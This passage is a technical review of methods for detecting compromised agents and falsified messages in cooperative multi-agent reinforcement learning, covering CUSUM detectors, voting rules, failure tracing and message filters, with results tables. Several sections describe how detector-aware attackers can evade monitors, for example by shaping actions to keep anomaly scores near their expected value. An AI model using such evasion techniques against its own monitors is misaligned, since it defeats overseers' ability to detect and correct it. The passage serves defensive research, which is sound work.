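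The mean doesn't depend on the situation the agents are in, even though the predictions change at every step. The discrete score lacks this property. An honest agent 4 averages −0.22 under the confident prediction above and −0.09 under the uncertain one. A constant mean lets the observer use CUSUM without knowing the distribution of the attacked data. It only looks for a lasting shift away from −d/2, in either direction, by keeping two sums:

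low sum = max{0, previous low sum + (−d/2 − z)/√(d/2) − w}

high sum = max{0, previous high sum + (z + d/2)/√(d/2) − w}.

The observer subtracts a small slack w at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The observer suspects the teammate when either sum exceeds its threshold.

Suppose an action has four numbers, so that normal scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Under attack, the scores average −8, which happens if each number typically lies twice as far from its prediction as usual. With a slack of 0.5, the low sum grows by

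(−2 + 8)/1.41 − 0.5 ≈ 3.74

per step. It reaches 18.7 after five steps and 22.5 after six, so with a threshold of 20, the alarm comes at the sixth step.

The high sum detects a teammate whose actions are too predictable. If an attacker always played the action agent 7 expected, every score would be 0. The high sum would then grow by 0.91 per step and cross the same threshold at step 22.

CUSUM's classical guarantees assume independent data, but successive scores in a game aren't independent. The observer therefore can't calculate its false-alarm rate from the threshold and has to measure it in normal play. The slack also needs tuning. In one test task, the AUC against random actions was 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 but 0.55 with a slack of 1. Kazari and colleagues used a different slack in most tasks, and a defender who has to choose one before seeing any attacks may get worse results.

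### Detection and lost reward

The 2025 experiments used four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package together. In Tag, three hunters chase a prey. In World Comm, four agents chase an opponent that can hide in forests. In Pistonball, ten pistons rise and fall to move a ball sideways. Kazari and colleagues trained the teams, then trained the predictors on 5,000 or 20,000 normal episodes, and then ran 500 episodes for each attack and 500 without an attack. The attacker controlled one agent, and a single alarm from any other agent counted as detection.

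The table gives the AUC for each attack, followed in brackets by the average team reward lost per episode, calculated from the paper's reward figures:

| Attack on one agent | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to minimise team reward | 0.996 (94.9) | 0.993 (36.9) | 0.995 (10.9) | 0.999 (145.5) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (62.9) | 0.843 (33.7) | 0.677 (7.2) | 0.997 (26.5) |
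| Small gradient-based changes | 0.674 (30.0) | 0.653 (11.4) | 0.884 (2.9) | 0.581 (13.5) |
| Detector-aware, low weight on stealth | 0.929 (84.2) | 0.988 (36.7) | 0.992 (9.8) | 0.907 (133.1) |
| Detector-aware, higher weight on stealth | 0.954 (76.9) | 0.968 (32.6) | 0.912 (7.5) | 0.876 (89.3) |

The most damaging attack was almost perfectly detectable in every task. The gradient-based attack was much harder to detect. It shifts each of the victim's actions in the direction that lowers the victim's own estimate of future reward, but keeps the altered action close to the original.

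Kazari and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very little effect on the team can partly escape detection. Random actions in World Comm have an AUC of only 0.677, yet they reduce the team's usual reward of 37.6 by 7.2, about two thirds of the reduction from the most damaging attack. In Multiwalker, the gradient-based attack has an AUC of 0.674 and does about a third as much damage as the most damaging one. An attack can also be easy to detect without doing much harm, as with random actions in Pistonball.

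The damaging attacks set off an alarm within about five steps on average, even at a very low false-alarm rate, and almost immediately in Multiwalker. These averages exclude attacks the observers missed. Even a fast alarm can't undo the actions that triggered it. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) makes the same objection to defences that filter corrupted messages, and studies a learner that never tries to identify the compromised agents.

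Two design choices account for much of the detector's success. First, the network predicts how the numbers in an action vary together. If a robot's two knees normally bend together, one bent knee and one straight knee should look suspicious even if each angle is common on its own. When Kazari and colleagues treated the numbers as independent, the AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. Second, the detector uses CUSUM. With a moving average instead, the AUC against random actions in Multiwalker fell to 0.68.

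The older detector, which divides each action range into intervals, did worse against the most damaging attack, with AUCs from 0.758 to 0.972. It did better against the gradient-based attack in Tag, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.653. A small change can push an action across the boundary between two intervals, which makes the score drop sharply.

### Attackers who know the score

An attacker who knows how the observers calculate their scores can look for harmful actions that still score well. The 2023 paper treats this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries to minimise the team's reward while keeping its own expected score, averaged over the window, above every observer's threshold.

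The moving window makes the problem too hard to solve directly, so Kazari and colleagues replace the limit on each window with a limit on a weighted sum of all future scores. Every attack that satisfies the original limit also satisfies the new one, so a defender who finds the worst attack under the new limit has an upper bound on the damage possible under the original. In practice, reinforcement learning may not find the worst attack, so the damage measured in an experiment may be below the true upper bound.

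In three of the four scenarios, attackers had to do less damage to avoid detection. In the fourth, a food-collecting task, an attacker that tried to avoid detection did as much damage as one that ignored the detector, and the observers caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for them to predict one another well, or that the task may require such exact coordination that a small change in behaviour ruins it.

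For continuous actions, the attacker's training reward at each step is

−[R + λ · (sum over observers of |z + d/2|)],

where R is the team's reward and λ is the weight on stealth. The attacker therefore gains when the team loses, and pays a penalty when its score moves away from the expected value of −d/2 in either direction. With the lower weight on stealth, these attackers did between 89% and 99% of the damage of the attacker that ignored the detector, but the AUC was still at least 0.907. With the higher weight, they did between 61% and 88% of the damage, and the lowest AUC was 0.876.

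Attackers that hide better may exist. In Multiwalker, doubling the weight on stealth made the attacker slightly easier to detect, raising the AUC from 0.929 to 0.954, which suggests that the attacker hadn't learned the best way to hide.

The score also ignores the direction of a deviation. In Pistonball, an action is a single number and the expected score is −0.5, which is the score of any movement exactly one standard deviation from the prediction. If an attacker knew agent 7's prediction and always moved the piston one standard deviation too low, both of agent 7's sums would stay at zero. A test that also tracked direction would catch this attacker quickly. A second observer with a different prediction might also catch it, since the same movement would get a different score.

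### Combining the observers' alarms

The simplest way to combine alarms is to suspect an agent as soon as any one observer does, but the team can also wait until at least u observers agree. All the experiments used the first rule with honest observers. The choice of rule matters when observers make mistakes or lie.

Suppose nine agents watch agent 4, and each has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a normal episode. The chance that at least one does so is 8.6%. If the team requires alarms from at least two agents, its chance of a false alarm falls to 0.34%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because all nine observers see the same unusual but honest action and may misjudge it together.

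The team also has to decide how long an alarm counts. Each observer has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 normal episodes, so if alarms never expire, agent 4 will almost certainly accumulate two or more. The voting rule of Fellouris and colleagues avoids this by counting only simultaneous alarms.

Under the any-one rule, a single dishonest observer can get any teammate flagged. Requiring two alarms prevents this, but the liar can still remove most of the rule's protection against honest mistakes by raising its alarm at once. One false alarm from the other eight observers is then enough to flag the teammate, and this has a probability of 7.7%. The liar can also stay silent during a real attack, so two honest observers have to notice it.

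To withstand up to l liars, the team needs u = l + 1, so that the liars can't flag an agent by themselves. As with lying sensors, the honest observers who can recognise the attack must outnumber the liars, so nine observers can tolerate at most four liars. Enough agents must also observe the victim. In Pistonball, each piston observes only its immediate neighbours, so the piston at either end has one observer, and a rule that requires two alarms could never flag it.

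*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* shows that if the observers' evidence is added up without such a rule, as in a pooled CUSUM, one liar can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the average time between false alarms instead of its logarithm. Reducing false alarms from one in 10,000 steps to one in a million would then multiply the delay by about a hundred instead of increasing it by about half.

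As a compromise for teams with at most one liar, the paper proposes dividing the observers into three groups. Each group pools its own evidence, and the team waits for two groups to raise an alarm. The liar can control only one group, and each honest group detects the attack faster than a single observer would.

Adding up only the smallest individual sums can save more time when there are several liars. Suppose two of the nine observers lie and the other seven can all recognise the attack. Adding the seven smallest sums then detects the attack about five times as fast as waiting for a third alarm when false alarms are very rare, according to the asymptotic formulas in Fellouris and colleagues. The gain should be smaller for teammates who all score the same action, because they share much of their evidence.

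A team can also rank its members by suspicion and flag a fixed number of them. *BARD-MARL* (2026) studies communicating traffic lights, some of which may have had their observations or actions altered by an attacker, and gives every agent a suspicion score. In its controlled experiments, the assumed share of compromised agents determines how many the detector flags. A real team rarely knows that share. If it assumes that two of its ten agents are compromised, this method flags two even when none are. *BARD-MARL* notes that a deployed system could apply a threshold to the scores instead.

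### What the predictor learns as normal

Action prediction assumes that the agents have stopped learning. If agent 4 finds a better way to do its job, its new actions will look as abnormal as an attack. The observers could keep retraining their networks, but the networks would then learn any attack that began before retraining as normal behaviour.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) detects compromised agents by comparing their internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it works) with a normal pattern. It updates that pattern gradually, so compromised agents that the detector missed have less influence on it. A slow attacker might still shift the pattern over time.

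The training data must also come from normal behaviour. If an attacker poisoned agent 4's rewards during training so that agent 4 learned to prefer arm B, a network that agent 7 trained afterwards would predict B and score that choice as normal. If someone then repaired agent 4 and it went back to choosing A, agent 7 would raise an alarm. Action prediction can therefore detect attacks that start after training, but it can't replace comparing reward records during training.

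The observers also have to see their teammates' actions or infer them, for example from a change in position. Kazari and colleagues tried a detector that used only each agent's own observations. At best, it could detect that something had changed, without identifying the victim. Its AUC against the most damaging attack was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag, and against random actions it was no better than guessing.

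A single Gaussian can describe sensible behaviour poorly. Suppose a teammate avoids an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1, equally often. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so steering straight at the obstacle gets the best possible score. The high sum would catch this only if it went on for many steps. Kazari and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption by reporting that normal scores averaged −2.010 in Multiwalker, where theory predicts −2, and were similarly close in the other tasks. But the mean of −d/2 depends only on the predicted mean and covariance being right. The steering example also has exactly the expected mean score, −0.5, so this check can't show that the distribution is Gaussian. The paper suggests that a central detector may be necessary for tasks with several distinct normal actions.

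A team of ten can need up to 90 networks if each agent keeps a separate one for every teammate. When agents have similar kinds of observations, sharing one network per teammate reduces this to ten, with almost no change in AUC. The method also worked with two victims at once in Multiwalker and Pistonball, where the AUC for detecting both was at least 0.98. However, the reported AUCs appear to count only alarms about the agents under attack, so they don't measure how often a team that watches all its members would flag one that isn't under attack.

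### Finding the first agent to fail

An innocent agent can look abnormal because of what a compromised teammate did. If agent 4 is compromised and drops its end of a package, agent 5 may stumble in a way that never occurred in normal play. The stumble may look more abnormal than the drop, so the first alarm may wrongly identify agent 5 as compromised.

In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to find the agent that failed first, which they call Patient-0. Their method has two stages and requires access to the agents' neural networks.

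The first stage checks how stable each agent's decisions are. Let J(o) be minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to its currently preferred action after observation o. The method changes the observation by a small amount η and compares the new value of J with a straight-line forecast:

error = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η].

The gradient ∇J(o) describes how J changes for tiny changes in the observation. A large error means J curves sharply, so a small change in what the agent sees could cause a large change in what it does. The method learns the usual range of this error for each agent from runs without failures. The first agent whose error exceeds its usual range is the initial suspect.

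The second stage checks whether a teammate caused the suspect's instability. It uses a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the state and all the agents' actions. For each teammate j, the method calculates how strongly j's action affects the suspect's estimated reward, and whether the harm grows faster or slower than in proportion to the change in j's action. If g is the gradient of the harm with respect to j's action and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

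D = gᵀHg

is positive when harm grows faster than in proportion and negative when it levels off. Over a short period before the alarm, the method adds up j's own abnormal errors, counting only steps with a positive D and giving recent steps more weight. It then moves to the teammate with the largest total and repeats the search from there. The search ends when no teammate has a significant influence or when it would return to an agent it has already visited.

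In one example with five agents, the attack hit agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1's error was the first to exceed its normal range, at step 7, while agent 3's error stayed fairly small. Tracing the influence back from agent 1 correctly identified agent 3 as the target.

Shefin and colleagues forced one agent at a time to take its worst action, in 500 episodes each of a navigation task with three and with five agents, and in 100 episodes of a StarCraft battle with three agents. They trained the teams with two learning algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO:

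| Task | Algorithm | First suspect correct | Misleading first alarms corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Navigation, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Navigation, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Navigation, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
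| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Random guessing would find the true source in a third of cases with three agents and a fifth with five. Most of the accuracy comes from the first stage, because the wrong agent seldom looked unstable first. When it did, the second stage found the true source in 40% to 71% of cases according to the paper's table, although its text gives a maximum of 76.9%.

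The StarCraft result for MADDPG suggests a further weakness, because the second stage raised accuracy only from 84% to 88.2%. If all the first stage's errors had been misleading alarms from affected teammates, correcting 70.8% of them would have raised accuracy to about 95%. So either most of the errors were of another kind, or the second stage also overturned some correct answers.

The method assumes that each episode has only one original failure, so it could fail if there were two attackers. It also needs gradients from every agent's policy and from a critic that sees all the actions, so it usually has to be run after the failure, with full access to the system. Action prediction needs much less access and can run during the task. A team could use action prediction to detect a problem and then this method to trace the cause before deciding which agent to remove, but Shefin and colleagues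 didn't test that combination.

### Harm that leaves the team's reward intact

Team reward is the easiest signal to monitor because every agent already receives it. Shefin and colleagues tested how well it reveals a spreading failure. They made one agent take the same harmful action at two moments in the same episode, one when their method predicted a strong effect on a particular teammate and one when it predicted little effect. A useful measure should show more harm in the first case. Team reward fell further in that case in 48% to 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The teammate's decisions stayed unstable for longer in that case in 54% to 82% of comparisons. In StarCraft, this second measure had only a small lead over team reward, with success rates of 54.5% and 59.7%.

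An attack can do harm while the reward rises. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies teams that have a reward for progress on the task and a separate safety cost for violating limits they are supposed to respect. The agents learn to earn as much reward as they can within those limits. Progress and safety often conflict. For example, a car can cross a junction sooner if it doesn't slow down for other traffic. An attacker who pushes the team past its safety limits may therefore raise its reward.

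In the experiments, the attacker slightly altered what some of the agents observed. In one task, six agents in a simulated robot-hand environment normally earned an average reward of 618.7 with a safety cost of 0. With three agents under attack, the average reward was 626.6 and the safety cost was 21.4. The increase in reward is well within the normal variation between episodes, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the team was doing fine. The same pattern appeared with other learning algorithms and in other tasks, though its strength varied.

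Zhu and colleagues suggest monitoring safety cost as well as reward, for example by comparing a critic's predicted cost with the team's actual cost. Their attacks count as stealthy because average reward doesn't fall, which is a weak test of stealth. The attacks work by changing the victims' actions, so teammates that predict those actions might notice the attacks, but the experiments didn't include such a detector.

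## Finding false messages between agents

An attacker can falsify agent 4's messages without changing its actions. Teammates that predict agent 4's actions then detect nothing unusual, but agent 7 may start to behave strangely because it relies on those messages. To find the cause, the team has to examine the messages.

### How a false message changes an action

Many trained agents use teammates' messages, along with their own observations, as inputs to their policies. An agent uses these inputs to calculate a Q-value for each action, its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action, and picks the action with the highest value. Suppose honest messages lead agent 7 to Q-values of 5.0 for arm A and 4.6 for arm B. A false message that changes these to 4.7 and 4.8 makes the agent choose B, but one that changes them to 4.9 and 4.7 doesn't affect its choice.

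Random errors in messages are a poor substitute for an attack in tests. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues studied simulated robots that exchange 16-bit messages. In one task, predators could see the prey only when it was nearby, and otherwise depended on messages. Flipping random bits hardly affected the predators' reward, however many were flipped, but the reward fell when a trained attacker chose the same number of bits to flip.

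How well a receiver can check a message depends partly on the message format. When people design the format, each part of a message has a fixed meaning. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, use a task in which nine agents each look for food of their own colour. An agent that sees another's food sends its own position and the distance to the food, so a receiver that sees the same spot could check the message against its own view.

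Agents can also learn their own signals. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) train agents to defend a computer network and, at the same time, to develop messages that take few resources to send. The meaning of these signals depends entirely on how the agents' neural networks use them, so a receiver usually can't translate one into a claim about the world and check that claim. It can still check whether the signal resembles earlier ones, or how the signal would change its own action.

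### A filter that repairs suspect messages

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early defence that tries to find false messages and restore their original content. The researchers first train an attacker to lower the team's reward by changing one agent's messages, with a penalty for moving them far from the originals. The agent's actions still follow its normal policy.

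The defence filters messages between senders and receivers using two neural networks, a detector and a reconstructor. The detector estimates the probability that each message is false and flags it at random with that probability. The reconstructor replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original. Other messages go through unchanged.

Both networks need training examples in which the experimenters know which messages were altered and what the originals were. The detector learns from labels marking the altered messages and from the team's reward under attack. The reconstructor learns to minimize the squared difference between its output and the original message. It also trains on unaltered messages, which it should return unchanged, so that false alarms do less harm.

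The reconstructor works only from the flagged message, so it can recover only information that the attacker left in it. For example, if agent 4's original message is 0.3 and the attacker usually adds 2, the reconstructor can learn to turn 2.3 back into 0.3. If the attacker instead sends 2 regardless of the original message, the reconstructor can only guess a typical value.

Xue and colleagues tested the filter with three learned communication methods. In a hunting task, agents using CommNet, which averages all messages, lost 40% of their reward under attack in an easier version and 33% in a harder one. With the filter, their reward rose back towards normal. In an easy traffic task, agents using TarMAC succeeded 99.9% of the time without an attack, 87.2% with one attacker, and 96.4% with the attacker and the filter. In the hard version, the rates were 94.9%, 88.8% and 93.2%, but the last two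 are uncertain by seven to eight points, so the recovery is unclear. Recovery was poor when the researchers replaced either part of the filter with random choices.

In these results, the filter faced the same attacker in training and testing. When the experimenters froze the filter and let the attacker learn again, the attacker found false messages that the filter handled badly, and the CommNet agents' reward fell by about 30% in the easier hunting task and 20% in the harder one.

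Xue and colleagues therefore train attackers and filters against each other, as opponents in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss:

1. They keep a collection of attackers and a collection of filters, and measure the team's reward for every pairing.
2. They calculate a Nash equilibrium between a mix of attackers and a mix of filters.
3. They train a new attacker against the mix of filters and a new filter against the mix of attackers, add both to the collections, and repeat.

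The final defence mixes filters so that an attacker can't prepare for just one. It gave the team more reward than a single filter in all six comparisons with one attacker. The largest gain was in the harder hunting task, where average reward rose from 31.9 to 35.4. In the easier version, it rose only from 40.7 to 41.8.

To test two attackers, the experimenters enlarged two StarCraft battles from three agents to four and made two of them malicious. The filter still restored cooperation, though it needed much more training. The mix of filters raised average reward from 15.5 to 15.9 in one battle and from 17.0 to 18.4 in the other. In the hunting task, the gains with two attackers were within the experimental uncertainty.

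An honest agent in those battles received two false messages and only one genuine message, so a majority vote could have failed. The filter could still work because it had learned what the attackers' messages looked like. The tests also assumed that the two attackers didn't coordinate. A team that has no examples of its attacker's messages, or that faces attackers who work together, has less reason to expect the same protection.

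### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues avoid the need for examples of attacks. Their defence, Ablated Message Ensemble, relies on honest messages containing enough overlapping information that many different subsets of them lead to similar actions. It works like this:

1. During training, without attacks, each agent learns to act on k messages drawn at random from those it receives.
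2. During use, the agent forms every possible subset of k messages and calculates which action it would take with each subset.
3. If it is choosing from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If its action consists of numbers, such as a speed and a direction, it takes the median of each number.

The attacker may replace fewer than half of the messages with anything at all. In a team of ten, agent 7 receives nine messages, so at most four can be false. Larger subsets tolerate fewer false messages, because one false message contaminates every subset that includes it. With k = 2, there are 36 pairs:

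| False messages among the nine | Pairs with only honest messages | Pairs with a false message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 26 |

For numerical actions, pairs of honest messages must form a majority, so k = 2 protects against two false messages. With k = 1, the agent considers each message separately and can tolerate four false messages.

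When honest pairs have this majority, each number in the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values that honest pairs suggest. If honest pairs suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, the agent will drive at a speed in that range. This is usually safe, but a value between two good choices can be bad. For example, steering left or right may avoid an obstacle, while steering between the two hits it.

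For a vote over a list of actions, the condition is instead that the winning action gets more votes than there are contaminated pairs. With two false messages, that means more than 15 votes. Meeting this condition guarantees that at least one honest pair voted for the winner. Suppose the 21 honest pairs split 12 to 9 between A and B, and the attacker gets all 15 contaminated pairs to vote for a third action. The third action wins with only 15 votes, so agent 7 can tell that the guarantee doesn't apply.

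Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is fairly weak. With two actions, if 17 honest pairs favour A and four favour B, the attacker can add 15 votes to B and win by 19 to 17. This outcome still meets the guarantee because some honest pairs chose B, although most honest pairs favoured A.

Sun and colleagues also derive guarantees for long-term reward. With a list of actions, if the voting condition holds at every step, the agent's total reward is at least as high as the worst total it could get by acting on random honest subsets. For actions made of numbers, the bound is

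reward under attack ≥ normal reward − (ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Normal reward is the expected total when the agent acts on random honest subsets. V_max is the largest possible total, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Among actions within the honest range, ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward, and ε_P measures the largest difference in what happens next. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V_max is 100. If ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01, the permitted loss is also 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when actions within the honest range have almost identical consequences.

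The experimental results were better than these worst-case guarantees would suggest. In the food task and in a stock-ordering task with ten agents, an agent using pairs of messages earned about as much with one or two false messages as with none, even when the attacker had learned to exploit that agent. With three false messages, which the guarantee for numerical actions does not cover, it still did better than an undefended agent or one trained against attacks. Those other agents sometimes earned less than an agent that ignored all messages.

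Comparing suggested actions can also help identify a false message. With k = 1, agent 7 calculates which action each message would lead it to take and measures how far that action is from the median. In a test over 20 episodes, two compromised senders were further from the median on average than six honest ones. If a team of 30 agents can remove one of three false messages, it can increase k from 5 to 8 and still tolerate the other two. But this distance measures disagreement, so it could also flag an honest agent that has seen something the others missed.

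### Which messages have the most influence

Some messages affect a receiver's choice far more than others. *Finding the Weakest Link* estimates this influence from the gradient, which describes how a small change in each number of a message would affect the receiver's preference among its actions. Each message's score is the sum of its absolute gradients. A message whose two numbers have gradients of 0.2 and −0.5 scores 0.7, while one with gradients of 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.2. The attacker changes the messages with the highest scores and also uses the scores to help choose a victim and when to attack. To calculate them, the attacker needs full knowledge of the agents' networks. A defender with the same knowledge could use the scores to decide which messages to check first, although the study doesn't test this.

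The study compares two communication methods in five tasks. Under observation sharing, agents send what they observe. Under Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), they learn when to send each of four signals, which are pairs of numbers such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacks altered messages to one agent at a time, in about 25%, 50% or 75% of steps, and could move a message by a distance of at most 1. Choosing messages by influence did at least as much harm as choosing them at random in 29 of 30 scenarios.

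This table shows normal reward and the lowest average reward under any of the main attacks at the 75% rate:

| Task | Observation sharing: normal | Under attack | RIAL: normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Hunting on a grid, 3 agents | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Hunting with diagonal moves, 3 agents | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Small traffic junction, up to 5 agents | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.10 |
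| Large traffic junction, up to 20 agents | −28.2 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −32.8 |

RIAL resisted the attacks much better in the traffic and hunting tasks, but not in navigation, where its reward fell to about zero. In the large traffic task at the 75% rate, attacks on observation sharing changed the receiver's action in at least 96% of attacked steps, compared with at most 2% for RIAL.

However, a changed action isn't always harmful. In the small traffic task, one attack on observation sharing changed the receiver's action every time but barely affected the reward, probably because it came at moments when the choice didn't matter. Some attacks improved performance, because the agents' normal actions weren't always the best. *Finding the Weakest Link* gives this as one reason for RIAL's resistance.

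The small set of signals may be another reason. Any two RIAL signals are at least 2 apart, so after any change smaller than 1, the original is still the nearest valid signal. If an attacker turns (1, 1) into (0.3, 0.8), a receiver could restore (1, 1). The study proposes this correction but tests only undefended agents. To get past the correction, an attacker would have to replace one valid signal with another, which a format check can't detect.

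Learned communication isn't robust in general. The methods that Xue and colleagues attacked were also learned, and one of them, CommNet, lost up to 40% of its reward. CommNet sends continuous numbers instead of choosing from a few separate signals, and Xue and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of a change, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Messages that receivers can decode

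*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Herm, a system whose messages can carry more information than four signals while still resisting interference. Herm gives each object and each property its own random list of numbers, usually no more than 256. It combines these lists with others that represent values, such as a position, and adds the results into one message. A receiver can reverse the steps and look up the closest known value. Random lists of this length are nearly unrelated, so moderate noise rarely makes one look like another. With 128 numbers, their typical similarity is about 0.09, where identical lists score 1.

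In two versions of a coordination task called Hallway, Herm succeeded 100% of the time without an attack and at least 90% of the time under every attack tested. The success rate of CroMAC, an earlier defence based on neural messages, fell from 99.3% to 0% in one version and from 98.1% to 13.5% in the other. Herm's advantage was smaller in StarCraft. In one battle, Herm's success rate fell from 67.2% to 18.6% under the most damaging attack.

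These tests altered messages with random noise or gradient-based changes, but didn't include a sender that correctly encodes a false position. Herm would deliver the false position intact, but a teammate able to decode it and see the same object could notice the contradiction.

### When no teammate has the same information

Song and colleagues also added subset voting to an existing communication method and tested it in Hallway. Even without an attack, it succeeded only 5.3% of the time in one version and 3.6% in the other. They explain that every message is essential in this task, so an agent that acts on only some of them lacks information it needs. In the StarCraft battle where Herm fell to 18.6%, the voting method succeeded 48.9% of the time without an attack. Under the stronger of two multi-step attacks it kept 36.0%, about the same as Herm's 33.9%.

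If several agents observe the same thing, they can vote on what is true, but they have fewer observations left for anything else. Suppose ten drones can each inspect three fields per round. If they divide the work, they cover 30 fields, but nobody can check any of their reports. If three drones inspect each field, two honest reports can outvote a false one, but the team covers only ten fields. Withstanding two lying drones takes five reports per field, which reduces coverage to six fields.

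Some teams can't arrange for two agents to observe the same thing. In one of Xue and colleagues' StarCraft battles, only a scout called the Overseer knows where the enemy is, and its teammates depend on its messages. A filter may recognise a crude change to such a message, but no teammate can confirm the position. In a simpler task used by Wu and colleagues, a speaker tells a listener which coloured target to go to. If the speaker names the wrong colour, the listener has no other message to compare it with, and a poor reward may be the first sign of the error.

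## Limiting suspect agents and checking rewards at the source

A listener that ends up at the wrong target can rely less on the speaker next time, even though it can't prove that the speaker lied. Agents also don't need to know who is guilty to ignore a peer for a while, leave the most extreme reports out of an average, or check a small share of rewards through a channel that the attacker can't alter.

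### Why one bad adviser is enough

Blocking suits the teams described earlier in which each agent explores a permanent set of arms and shares only recommendations. In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) divide the run into phases that grow longer. In the version they tested, phase j ends at round j², so a million rounds contain 1,000 phases. During a phase, an agent pulls only its permanent arms and two temporary ones. At the end of the phase, it asks a random teammate for its best arm. If that arm is new to the agent, the agent drops the worse of its two temporary arms and takes the new one instead.

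Suppose ten honest agents choosing among 100 arms have one malicious teammate, which recommends arms at random. An honest agent asks this teammate for advice in one phase out of ten, and the teammate names any particular arm one time in 100. The teammate therefore recommends each bad arm to that agent about once in 1,000 phases.

That is rare, but however late a bad arm arrives, its UCB bonus makes the agent pull it on the order of log T/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between that arm and the best one. Each pull adds Δ to its regret. In a long enough run every bad arm arrives, so the agent eventually explores all 100 arms and its regret is of order K log T/Δ, as if it had learned alone. More honest teammates make the bad advice rarer but don't stop it, so this result holds for any number of them.

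### Blocking for longer and longer

In Vial and colleagues' remedy, each agent judges advice by its results. If a recommended arm isn't the agent's most-pulled arm in the next phase, j, the agent ignores the recommending peer until phase j^η. With η = 2, a failure in phase 10 makes the agent ignore the peer until phase 100, and another failure soon afterwards extends this until after phase 10,000. Once an honest agent reliably recognises the best arm, a malicious peer can therefore get it to try at most two more bad arms between phase 10 and phase 1,000.

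Early blocks are short because honest agents also give bad advice at first, when they have seen few rewards and may have been unlucky with a good arm. A permanent ban could cut a team off from the only agent that has the best arm in its permanent set. A mistaken block in phase 3 lasts only until phase 9.

With n honest agents and m malicious ones, regret for each honest agent is of order

(m + K/n) · log T / Δ,

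and never of a higher order than that of a lone agent. The constants matter when the team is small. If all bad arms have the same gap and η = 2, the part of the bound that grows with T is proportional to 3(m + 2) + S + 1, where S is the size of a permanent set. For a lone agent it is proportional to K − 1. With 100 arms, two malicious agents and ten permanent arms each, that makes 23 compared with 99.

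Blocking can help even when most of the team is malicious, because each agent tests advice on its own rewards. A vote among sensors, by contrast, fails once half of them lie. With 1,000 arms, ten honest agents, 30 malicious ones and 100 permanent arms each, the comparison is 197 to 999.

The method needs at least one honest agent to have the best arm in its permanent set. If the team divided the arms among its members, a malicious agent might receive the best arm and never mention it. Overlapping random sets reduce this risk but require more exploration. For a 95% chance of covering the best arm with ten honest agents and 100 arms, the paper's formula gives each agent 30 permanent arms instead of ten, which raises the 23 in the example to 43. The agents also need to know roughly how many of them are honest to choose the size of these sets.

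The theorem is informative only in the very long run, because its bound includes a term that doesn't grow with T but is of the order of (S/Δ²)⁸ with the settings from the experiments. For S = 10 and a gap of 0.1, that term is 10²⁴, more regret than any real team could accumulate. The practical case for blocking therefore depends on simulations. With 25 honest agents, ten malicious ones and 100 arms, blocking reduced the algorithm's regret by more than half. The result was closer to that of agents who knew from the start whom to ignore than to that of agents who learned alone.

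### When agents are not all connected

In those simulations, every agent could ask every other agent. Vial and colleagues later found that the same blocking rule can fail badly in a sparser network.

The paper's example is a line of honest agents, each also linked to one malicious agent. The best arm starts near one end and has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The malicious agent recommends a mediocre arm to an honest agent just before that agent's neighbour, which doesn't yet have a better arm to recommend, suggests a bad one. The bad arm does worse than the mediocre one, so the agent blocks its honest neighbour. When the block is about to expire, the malicious agent does the same thing one place further along the line, where the next block lasts far longer. One block ends in phase 66,564 and the next in phase 4.4 billion.

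The chance that the malicious agent breaks every link in time shrinks exponentially as the line gets longer. But the delay grows doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially), so the expected regret of the last agent in the line is still enormous.

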